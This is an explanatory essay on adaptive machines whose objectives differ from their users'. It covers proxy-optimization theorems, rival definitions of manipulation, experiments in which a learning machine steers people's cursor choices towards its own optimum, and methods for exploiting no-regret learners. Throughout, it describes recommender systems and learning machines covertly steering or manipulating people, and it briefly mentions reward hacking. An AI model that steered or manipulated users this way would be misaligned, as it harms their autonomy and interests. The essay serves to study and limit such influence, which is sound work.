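# When adaptive machines and people have different goals: how machines influence human behaviour, and how that influence can be detected and limited

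## What are a machine's goals, and when is its influence on people manipulation?

An adaptive machine changes its actions, or its rule for choosing them, in response to what people do. Social media feeds, shopping sites, fitness apps and chatbots all do this to some degree. Their users also adapt, by forming habits, learning what the system is good for, and changing their minds because of things they read there. Researchers in machine learning, game theory, philosophy and law study what happens when both sides adapt but have different goals, and whether the machine then shifts people's actions, beliefs or preferences towards those that raise its score.

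A machine's goal is its objective, the quantity that engineers train it to increase (a reward) or decrease (a cost). Calling this a goal does not imply that the machine wants anything. A video feed might earn one point of reward for each minute watched, and a delivery robot might incur a cost for each minute of delay. A policy is the rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does, such as "after 11 p.m., show short clips". Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that find a policy by trial and error. The system acts, collects a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more.

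Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe the machine and its user with the same formula. Each has some available actions, some beliefs $P$ about what will follow from an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and a utility $U$ for each outcome $s'$. Each picks the action with the highest expected utility:

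$$EU(a,s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a,s)\,U(a,s')$$

Neither people nor machines compute this in full. People use rules of thumb, and so do most learning systems. These systems often keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, without working out why one action earns more than another.

Suppose a feed earns one point per minute watched. It can offer a user, Ana, either a 12-minute cooking lesson, which she plays 30% of the time, or a string of argument clips, which she plays 60% of the time and watches for 8 minutes on average. The lesson yields 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 expected minutes and the clips 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The feed estimates these averages by trying both, and gradually shows the clips more often while still testing the lesson now and then (engineers call this a bandit algorithm). The clips are then its best response to Ana, meaning the action that earns it the most points given what she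 does. But Ana also learns, and if the clips begin to annoy her and she plays them only 40% of the time, they yield 3.2 minutes and the lesson becomes the best response. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for the feed and one for Ana, at which this mutual adjustment settles.

Nothing in that arithmetic depends on what Ana would say about her evening.

### How the goals come apart

Goal divergence is a difference between the outcomes that score best on the machine's objective and those that are best by the person's own standards. It has three sources, which need different fixes.

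The plainest source of conflict between a machine's goals and a user's is that the operator wants something different from what the user wants. A company deploys a feed to make money, or a campaign deploys one to spread a message, and the feed's objective reflects that purpose. Burr and colleagues describe how Google's advertising system ranks adverts by combining what each advertiser will pay with the probability that the user will click. Measuring what the user likes more accurately would not remove the conflict, because the system already does what its operator wants.

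Even an operator who sincerely wants to serve users has to score the machine on something countable. This is usually engagement, meaning clicks, replies, time spent and other measured use, taken as a sign of value to the user. Burr and colleagues point out that the technical literature often treats "maximise relevance for the user" and "maximise the click-through rate" as one goal, but they are different. A click shows that an item was rewarding enough to click, but not why. The same behaviour can also mean opposite things in different products. A search engine has done well when the user finds a link and leaves quickly, while a quick exit from a social network's feed usually counts as failure.

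Finally, a person's momentary choices can differ from their considered preferences, the ones they would endorse on reflection. A feed could measure Ana's midnight choices perfectly and still serve her badly, because at breakfast she wishes she had gone to bed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of someone who stays on a platform without wanting to and doesn't do the laundry; repeated over time, this can add up to years of scrolling. One remedy is to ask people about their preferences at a calmer moment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and use the answer in its recommendations, but notes that a platform may have a direct interest in ignoring the answer.

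### What it costs to leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result about how bad an objective can be when it omits some of what people value. They describe the world as a list of L attributes. A person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine receives a proxy objective that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. It then increases the proxy step by step until it can go no higher.

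The first theorem is that if this process settles on some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. The table follows one possible path through this example, with a floor of zero and a starting point chosen for illustration.

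| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Early gains | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further on | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises with it at first, then falls below its starting value, so an operator who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the proxy was good.

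According to the second theorem, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given level or lower, however low that level is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for any given level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this condition as meaning that a push too far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable.

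The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but objects to the second on two grounds. First, floors can limit losses enough that people end up better off. If the feed in the table had started at 3 on all four attributes, a total of 12, the same machine would still have ended at 14.1 and left everyone better off. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, but surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth's replacement condition, which is easier to check, is that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this holds, optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were. A starting total of 12 does not meet the condition, but the table's starting total of 18 does, because with diversity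 at zero the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3.

Both results concern the long run and don't show how soon problems appear. Two newer papers extend them in different directions. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that an objective that mentions everything can still be unsafe. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect, a machine can agree with people about every state except one, rate that one highest, and reach it once its optimising power is unlimited. Their example is a railway junction with four switch settings, where the machine scores three correctly but gives the highest score to the one that causes a crash. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also show that fixed objectives that score outcomes can lead to catastrophe,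 but only when agents are very capable. They note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and they prove that limiting capability to the right degree produces valuable results.

A real feed probably belongs somewhere in the middle rows of the table, because it has limited power and its owners revise its objective. There is little doubt that such cases exist, because Carroll and colleagues report that recommender companies have had to explicitly demote angry content and clickbait.

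### Trading, nudging, deception and coercion

A machine can only collect a reward that depends on people by influencing them. Influence here means any change in a person's actions, beliefs or preferences that the machine's behaviour causes. Most influence is harmless. Burr and colleagues classify it by the part of the user's decision that the machine acts on.

Coercion changes which actions are available to Ana. Mild cases include an advert she cannot skip and a service that opens only after she hands over personal data. Deception leaves those actions unchanged but misleads her about what they will bring, as clickbait does, so she chooses sensibly based on false information. Burr and colleagues call everything else persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In trading, the machine offers something that raises her utility as well as its own score. For example, the feed finds a good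 cooking lesson, she enjoys it, and the time she spends watching raises the feed's score. The machine need not share her goal for this to work. In nudging, the machine changes neither the incentives nor the facts, but targets her biases and mental shortcuts through defaults, ordering, social cues or emotional associations. A nudge may help her, like a well-timed reminder to go to bed, or hurt her. Nudges can also be tailored to the person. Burr and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues on 3.5 million people, in which adverts matched to a personality trait drew up to 40% more clicks than mismatched or generic ones.

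All four leave the user's beliefs and wants roughly as they were, but these may change over months of use. Burr and colleagues treat such lasting changes as separate, second-order effects, which can arise even when the machine's reward depends only on the next click.

Manipulation isn't on this list. Deception presumably counts as manipulation and trading presumably doesn't, while nudging is a borderline case. Deciding what counts requires a criterion, and several have been proposed.

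### Rival criteria for manipulation

Carroll and colleagues organise the study of manipulation around incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't claim that the four together define manipulation. Each captures part of the concept but has a counterexample.

A machine has an incentive to change a person if doing so helps it achieve its objective. Formally, a diagram of causes and effects must contain a path from the machine's action to its reward that passes through the person's behaviour or state of mind. This is the easiest of the four to check from the outside, given the training set-up, but it is too broad. A tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve test results has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless without it. A system also may not act on an incentive, for example if it was trained too briefly or on too little data.

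Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from flukes. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds. One practical check is whether the system changes tactics to keep its influence when the old tactic stops working. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and some proposed definitions require access to the system's model of the world, which nobody can inspect in many systems.

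Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is central to the best-known definition, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which describes manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weak points in someone's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still relies on covertness, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Yet much ordinary manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is happening. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips to argue against tying manipulation closely to covertness. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*,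 adds the example of a subscription that takes a minute to start and an exhausting hour to cancel. Carroll and colleagues would call such cases coercion, because they class influence that a person notices and does not accept as coercive. That label works for the subscription but seems strained for the guilt trip. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

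A machine's action harms a person if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. This is hard to judge because it requires a baseline. The person's starting state is a poor one, since people change anyway, and "without the recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all. Choosing a baseline therefore involves a value judgement.

Another tradition defines manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It defines an output as manipulative if the output is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade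 their decision-making. Such influence can bypass reason by working outside the person's awareness, or counter it by stirring a feeling that the person notices but that overrides their better judgement. The second kind includes guilt trips, which a definition based on covertness would leave out.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning and autonomy, and manipulation involves it even when things turn out well. Outcome harm is harm that results from the changed belief or action, and honest persuasion can cause it too. Someone persuaded by good arguments to eat a healthier diet may develop an eating disorder. They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

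The distinction is clearer in theory than in practice, as they admit. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence while also shaming the client. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice. Klenk goes further, noting that much legitimate influence bypasses conscious deliberation too, such as taking a credible witness at their word. Klenk also doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone, since "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

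Klenk discusses two further accounts that focus on the influencer. Robert Noggle's trickery account defines manipulation as influence that aims to get someone to believe, want or feel something they shouldn't. Klenk's own indifference account requires only that the influence aims at an effect and that the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator need not want the person to make a mistake, and may simply not care whether they do.

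Suppose Ana's feed has learned to play argument clips automatically after 11 p.m., because that keeps her watching longest. She stays up forty minutes longer than she planned. The clips contain nothing false, she knows that software picks them, and no employee has ever thought about her.

| Criterion | Is it manipulation? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Condition met | Minutes watched depend on her behaviour; a lasting habit pays only if the objective counts later sessions |
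| Intent | Unclear | Whether switching tactics to keep her watching counts as planning |
| Covertness | Partly | She knows that a recommender exists, but not what it has picked up about her at 11 p.m. |
| Harm | Depends on the baseline | Whether she would otherwise have slept or opened another app |
| Degraded reasoning (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably | Whether autoplay and anger exploit a bias or merely suit her taste |
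| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Nobody aims to lead her into a mistake |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | The clips are there because they hold attention |

Under the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the feed probably wouldn't count as manipulation either, since most people know that platforms want their time. The definition fits a chatbot with a secret sponsor much better.

If the feed instead plays the cooking lesson at lunchtime, again because it earns the most minutes, and Ana is delighted with it, then the feed is no longer manipulating her under the accounts based on harm and degraded reasoning. Under the indifference account it still is, because the lesson is there to hold her attention and any reasons it gives her are incidental. Klenk accepts this conclusion about recommenders that select for engagement. But it is a serious drawback of the account that it groups exchanges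 that benefit both sides with tricks that benefit only one.

### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from a philosophical dispute about intention. If manipulation requires an intention and software has none, then Ana's feed cannot manipulate her, however much it affects how she spends her evenings.

Some good reasons support that view. Ordinary usage seems to treat manipulation as something a person does on purpose, and both the Susser definition and the trickery account include this condition. If intent isn't required, accidents can also count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying actions at random, happens once on one that is covert, harmful and rewarded. "Manipulation" seems too strong a word for this. Calling the algorithm the manipulator may also make the company look like a bystander, and Carroll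 and colleagues are careful to say that talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers of responsibility.

The case against defining manipulation by intention starts from examples. Klenk describes an operator who runs automated A/B tests, in which software shows different page designs to different visitors and then installs whichever sells most. The winner may well contain a classic manipulative design. The operator only wanted sales and the software had no intentions, so on an intention-based account nobody has manipulated anyone. Yet the software installed the design because of its effect on visitors. *Rethinking Manipulation* argues more generally that influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intends it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* concludes that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and that looking for bad intentions among particular engineers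 misses the problem.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* proposes a legal compromise that would attribute intention to a system based on its designers, the product's purpose, its user, or effects that someone could have foreseen, much as negligence law does. This still ties intention to people, but it gets harder to apply as systems act more independently of their makers.

The functional view seems stronger for studying adaptive machines. A feed that tries a thousand sequences and keeps the one that holds Ana's attention longest finds her weak point as reliably as a schemer would, and an account of manipulation that leaves this out misses the cases that prompted the question. The functional view can also exclude flukes by requiring that the behaviour persist because it was rewarded. Function alone doesn't settle whether the cooking lesson is manipulation, so the definition must also include the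 effect on reasoning. Manipulation is then influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, often covertly, whether or not anyone intended it. Blame is a separate matter, and it falls on the people who chose the objective and those who kept the feed running once they could see what it had learned to do.

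## How can a machine steer a person who acts in their own interest?

A machine can steer a person to the outcome that best serves its own objective without deceiving them or exploiting a bias. The person may make the best available choice every time, while the machine controls what each choice leads to. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) demonstrated this in an experiment. People recruited online moved a cursor left or right to try to keep a black bar on a computer screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position and on a number that the machine set and the person never saw. The machine's objective was to minimise a different quantity. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

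### Two costs and four equilibria

Let $h$ be the cursor position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and $m$ the machine's number. The person's cost, which set the height of the bar, was

$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

and the machine's cost was

$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

The person's cost falls to zero at $h=0.1$, $m=0.7$, and the machine's at $h=0$, $m=0$. Neither can reach its zero-cost point alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers. Economists call this a general-sum game, meaning that the players' interests neither coincide nor fully conflict. The point where play settles depends on which player anticipates the other.

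Suppose neither side anticipates the other's reaction. For any fixed $m$, the person's cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to $h$ is zero, which gives the best response $h=m/3-2/15$. The machine's best response to a fixed $h$ is $m=h$. Both conditions hold only at (−0.2, −0.2). This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own action. It is a sensible default for two players who keep reacting to each other. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people in continuous movement games mostly settled at Nash equilibria.

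If the person learns that the machine copies the cursor, they can replace $m$ with $h$ in their own cost, which becomes $0.4h^2-0.16h+0.096$ and is lowest at $h=0.2$. The point (0.2, 0.2) is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person, as leader, picks an action knowing how the machine will respond. If both sides anticipate each other, each has a conjecture about how the other reacts to a small change in its own action. When each acts optimally on its conjecture and both conjectures are correct, the result is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, here at about (0.276, 0.373).

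Finally, the machine can commit to a policy instead of a number. If it always plays $m=Lh$ for some slope $L$, the person's cost becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac23L+\tfrac{7}{15}L^2\right)h^2+\left(\tfrac{2}{15}-\tfrac{22}{75}L\right)h+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

At $L=5/11$ the middle term disappears, leaving a parabola whose lowest point is at $h=0$. The person moves the cursor to 0 because that makes the bar smallest. Then $m$ is also 0, and the machine gets a perfect score. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium because the leader commits to a rule for responding rather than to an action.

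| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg (machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The machine steers the person through their interest in $m$. At (0, 0), a small move to the left would lower the person's cost at a rate of 0.133 per unit if the machine held still. But the person also prefers a higher $m$, and each unit that $m$ drops raises their cost by 0.293. With a slope of 5/11, moving one unit left lowers $m$ by 5/11 of a unit, which adds 0.293 × 5/11 = 0.133 to their cost and cancels the gain. Moving the cursor to either 0.2 or −0.2 raises the cost to 0.112. A person who didn't care about $m$ would ignore the slope, so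 the machine couldn't steer them.

### Is the person worse off?

Whether steering leaves the person worse off depends on the baseline. Compared with the Stackelberg equilibrium, steering raises the person's cost by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, it lowers the person's cost by a third and also lowers the machine's.

If we compare steering with a machine that doesn't adapt, whether steering harms the person depends on where that machine is fixed. If it is fixed at −0.2, the person's best reply leads to the Nash point, and steering them away from it leaves them better off. If it is fixed at 0, their best reply is −0.133 at a cost of 0.087, and steering leaves them slightly worse off. So the difficulty that Carroll and colleagues found in choosing a baseline for harm remains even when every cost is known precisely.

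The type of influence also depends on the starting point. In Burr and colleagues' terms, moving someone from the Nash equilibrium to the machine's optimum looks like trading, since both scores improve. Moving them there from the Stackelberg point is closer to coercion, because the machine has taken away the combinations of $h$ and $m$ that the person would have preferred. The machine doesn't weaken the person's reasoning in either case. They draw the right conclusion from the bar, although they don't know why it behaves as it does. The influence is covert, but it probably isn't manipulation if manipulation has to bypass or degrade someone's reasoning.

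The loss is small only because of where the designers put the machine's optimum. The person's cost function is bowl-shaped, and its contours are nested ellipses around (0.1, 0.7). On a straight line that just touches one of these ellipses, the person's cost is lowest at the point of contact. A machine can therefore pick almost any target and use the line that touches the contour there, which makes the target the person's best choice. If the target were (0.6, −0.6), the line would have a slope of about 1.21, and the person's lowest possible cost on it would be 0.736, more than five times the Nash cost. With these two cost functions, Chasnov and colleagues tried only targets within 0.1 of zero in each direction, so they didn't test whether people would stay at a target this bad for them.

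### The three experiments

Each experiment had 20 new participants, who received a fixed $2 for 10 to 14 minutes of play. The screen looked the same in all three experiments, which differed only in how the machine adapted.

In the first, the machine used gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction lowers the cost. Sixty times a second it did the following:

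1. It read the cursor position $h$.
2. It computed the slope of its own cost with respect to $m$, which is $m-h$.
3. It moved $m$ towards $h$ by a fraction α of the gap between them.

The researchers tested seven values of the rate α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at 1 it copied the cursor at once. A rate of 0.003 closes half the gap in about four seconds, and a rate of 0.1 does so in about a tenth of a second. Each person played two 40-second trials at every rate, in random order. The researchers swapped left and right in one trial of each pair so that people couldn't memorise the answer.

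People's actions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash prediction of −0.2 when the machine adapted at its slowest rate, and from the Stackelberg prediction of 0.2 at its fastest. Suppose someone at the Nash point moves the cursor 0.1 to the right. If the machine stays where it is, their cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149 and they move back. If the machine follows, their cost falls to 0.116 and they keep going. They don't need to know that a machine exists. A simulated person who nudged the cursor, waited for the machine to react and kept any change that lowered the cost showed the same shift.

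The person gained from the faster machine, and the machine's predicted cost is 0.020 at both its slowest and fastest speeds. So a machine whose goal differs from a person's can serve that person better by being quick and predictable, even if nobody designed it to help.

In the second experiment the machine tried to work out how the person reacted to it. It began with $m=h$ and then repeated these steps for ten rounds:

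1. It played a 20-second trial with its current policy, and another with the same slope but a constant added to $m$.
2. It divided the change in the person's median action by the change in its own. The result, $\tilde L_H$, was its conjecture about the person's policy.
3. It adopted the slope that would be best if the conjecture were right, $L_M=(1-2\tilde L_H)/(1-\tilde L_H)$.

If the person responds perfectly, the first conjecture is −0.2, and the machine's slope rises from 1 to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30 before settling at about 1.35. By the last round, the slopes on both sides were indistinguishable from the predicted ones. The actions had moved past the Stackelberg point but stopped short of the predicted equilibrium by a statistically significant amount.

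The more elaborate machine also did worse by its own standard. As the theory predicts, its cost rose from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's fell from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine chose each new slope as the best reply to how the person had reacted to the previous one, but its calculation didn't account for the person adapting to the new slope.

The third experiment brought that reaction into the calculation, with a simpler method called policy gradient. The machine again started from $m=h$:

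1. It played one trial with slope $L$ and recorded its own median cost.
2. It played another with a slightly different slope, $L+\Delta$, and recorded its cost again.
3. It divided the difference in cost by $\Delta$ to estimate whether a steeper or flatter slope would pay.
4. It changed $L$ in the cheaper direction, by twice the estimate.

With a starting slope of 1, the theory predicts a first estimate of 0.06, which should lower the slope to 0.88. After ten rounds, people's median actions had moved from near 0.2 to near 0. This time, the machine gained and the person lost compared with the start. The machine's final costs were not significantly different from zero, its best possible score.

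These results are weaker than they may sound. The final actions were barely statistically indistinguishable from the machine's optimum, with P-values of 0.07 and 0.06 against a threshold of 0.05. The published statistics also seem to come from about ten data points rather than twenty, because the t-statistic for every comparison in this experiment is about three times the effect size, and twenty people would give a ratio of about 4.4. This may be a reporting error, but a test on so few people can easily miss a real difference. The overall movement towards the machine's optimum is still far too large to be due to chance.

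The final slopes for both the human and the machine missed their predicted values. The machine's was significantly above the predicted 5/11, or 0.455. Ten rounds may have been too few, since even with perfect estimates the formula gives a slope of about 0.47 at the last round. Chasnov and colleagues write that "actions or policies" converged to their predicted values in all three experiments, but only the policies matched in the second experiment and only the actions in the third.

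In further runs, the machine still steered people to its optimum when its policy started from a slope of 0, when its optimum was at other points on a small grid, and when the person had a non-quadratic cost function and the machine's optimum was at (0.5, 0.5).

The machine never estimated the person's cost function. Earlier approaches observed a person's behaviour, inferred their goal, and planned around it. This machine needed the cursor's position, the machine's own target point, and its own score. The researchers could compute 5/11 because they had written both cost functions, but the machine approached it by trial and error. A system can therefore steer people without any model of what they want, and an auditor who looks for such a model may not find one. Working without a model can also be useful in a machine meant to help. An exoskeleton, for example, could treat its wearer's energy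 use as its own cost and adapt without a theory of how the wearer walks.

### Speed and information

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the gradient-descent experiment with up to two numbers on each side and 30 people per version. Some participants saw a circle that grew with their current cost. Others saw a heat map around the cursor, with a 7-by-7 grid of dots showing what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same.

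With the circle, play again moved from near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly. In this game, the machine's optimum lies halfway between these two points. At the middle rate of 0.01, people ended up close to that optimum and the machine's cost was close to zero. An operator could find this setting by trying a few speeds and keeping the one with the best score, without thinking about policies or incentives.

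The heat map moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle rate their costs went up. This is probably because the map shows the best reply to the machine's present action, so it is accurate only if that action stays fixed. It leaves out how the machine will respond to the person's move. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when the machine was slow and on the colour at the cursor when it was fast. If this is right, giving people more true information about their own costs can make them worse off, because the information omits how an adaptive machine will respond.

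Another possible explanation is that the machine adapted more slowly with the heat map, which would also shift play towards Nash. The software took 60 samples a second with the circle and only 24 with the heat map. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, then the same nominal rate was two and a half times slower in the heat-map version. Running both displays at the same sampling rate could separate the two effects.

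### Beyond the bar

The participants in these studies had no goals of their own in the game. The researchers assigned them a cost, showed it on the screen immediately, and paid them the same however well they did. Losses in everyday life are harder to see. Someone watching clips at midnight can't see how tired they will be the next morning. Poor feedback would make people respond less precisely, and so make steering less accurate, but it would also make losses harder to notice and avoid.

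A single slope is also easy to tune. The machine needed 20 trials of 20 seconds, less than seven minutes, to bring one number close to its target. A recommender has many more settings, and testing them one at a time on one person would take too long, but a company with millions of users can spread the tests among them. Isa and colleagues simulated a game with 64 human and 128 machine dimensions and saw the same shift between equilibria, but their simulated person was a short algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about how people behave.

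The participants couldn't see the machine's actions, and the sessions were too short for them to grow suspicious. One wrote afterwards that they hadn't understood the aim of the study but that it was always nice to play. The experiment also gave them no alternative to playing. A user who can close the app has an option that isn't on the machine's line, which limits how bad an outcome the machine can impose. Because the cost function stayed fixed, the experiments show a machine changing what people do but provide no evidence about whether it can change what they believe or want.

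In the third experiment, the machine compares two slopes and moves towards the one that serves its goal better. A person who understood this could move the cursor to make the flatter slope look worse to the machine, and so push it back to the slopes they prefer. They would have to accept a bigger bar for a trial or two, and they would have to know that the machine was choosing between slopes. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end. They saw no sign of this regress, possibly because neither the people nor the machines had the resources for it.

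Older evidence also suggests that people don't readily adjust to the kind of opponent they face. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002), people played one of two repeated games against computers running learning algorithms. They played much the same way whichever opponent they faced. The algorithms were better than people at detecting openings they could exploit, but responded too weakly to earn more from them. By contrast, policy gradient succeeded in the bar game because it kept adjusting its play to raise its own score until the score stopped improving.

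### Exploiting a good track record

The people in the bar game responded to the machine's current policy. A machine can also steer people by exploiting how they learn from the past. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses a repeated game between an "optimizer", who plans ahead, and a no-regret learner. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, which is a reasonable standard for sensible learning.

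The optimizer can always secure roughly its Stackelberg value against such a learner. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and letting the learner respond as well as possible. To secure it, the optimizer plays that strategy, or one very close to it, until the learner has adapted. Against some learners, the optimizer can earn more. Deng and colleagues prove this with a small game, shown here with 0.1 standing for a small positive payoff. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

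| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned it the most in total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total rises to 50, while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Left loses one point per round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best choice in every round, but its total is still −450 and only returns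 to 0 at the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimizer collects 2 points in each, for a total of 900.

The learner ends with 0 points and no regret, the usual standard for judging its play, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. A service that is generous until customers trust it and then gets worse could work the same way on people who judge it by its whole history.

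The learner is vulnerable because it judges each action by its total over all rounds. Deng and colleagues call learners that favour the action with the best total record "mean-based", and several widely used algorithms are of this kind. No swap regret is a stricter standard, which tests whether the learner could have done better by replacing one of its actions with another in just the rounds when it used that action. The learner above fails badly, since playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it chose Right would have earned 450 points. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why a learner that meets the standard resists the trick. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right, and Middle immediately leads in that record.

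Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't do better than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The same holds when the learner has only two actions, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds the converse, that a no-regret algorithm is safe from this kind of exploitation only if it also has no swap regret. Researchers call such algorithms "non-manipulable", meaning only that an opponent gains nothing by varying its play over time. An opponent can still steer a non-manipulable learner to the Stackelberg outcome, and Hartline notes that the protection can take a very long time to take effect.

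The protection also weakens when there are several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers who each use a pricing algorithm in a marketplace whose owner knows much more than they do. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to exploit them jointly. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this, but the algorithms must find a Nash equilibrium in each round, and they prove that no efficient method exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory. However, several learners aren't always easier to exploit than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value.

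Deng and colleagues' optimizer plans its switch from a known payoff table, which the machine in the bar game did not have. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an optimizer that must learn to steer during play cannot do so against every no-regret learner, though it can if the learner's algorithm meets further conditions. The participants in the bar game were unusually easy to learn from because they settled close to their best response within each 20-second trial, so the machine could clearly measure how they responded to each slope it tried.

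It is less clear whether the two-stage trick works on people. Hartline describes work by Nisan and Noti, who inferred people's preferences from several laboratory experiments by assuming that people tend to have low regret. Their predictions were more accurate than those of classical economic models. But a learner who keeps one running total and a learner who keeps a separate record for each action can both have low regret, and the trick works only on the first.

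## How far can a machine steer choices by controlling the feedback people get?

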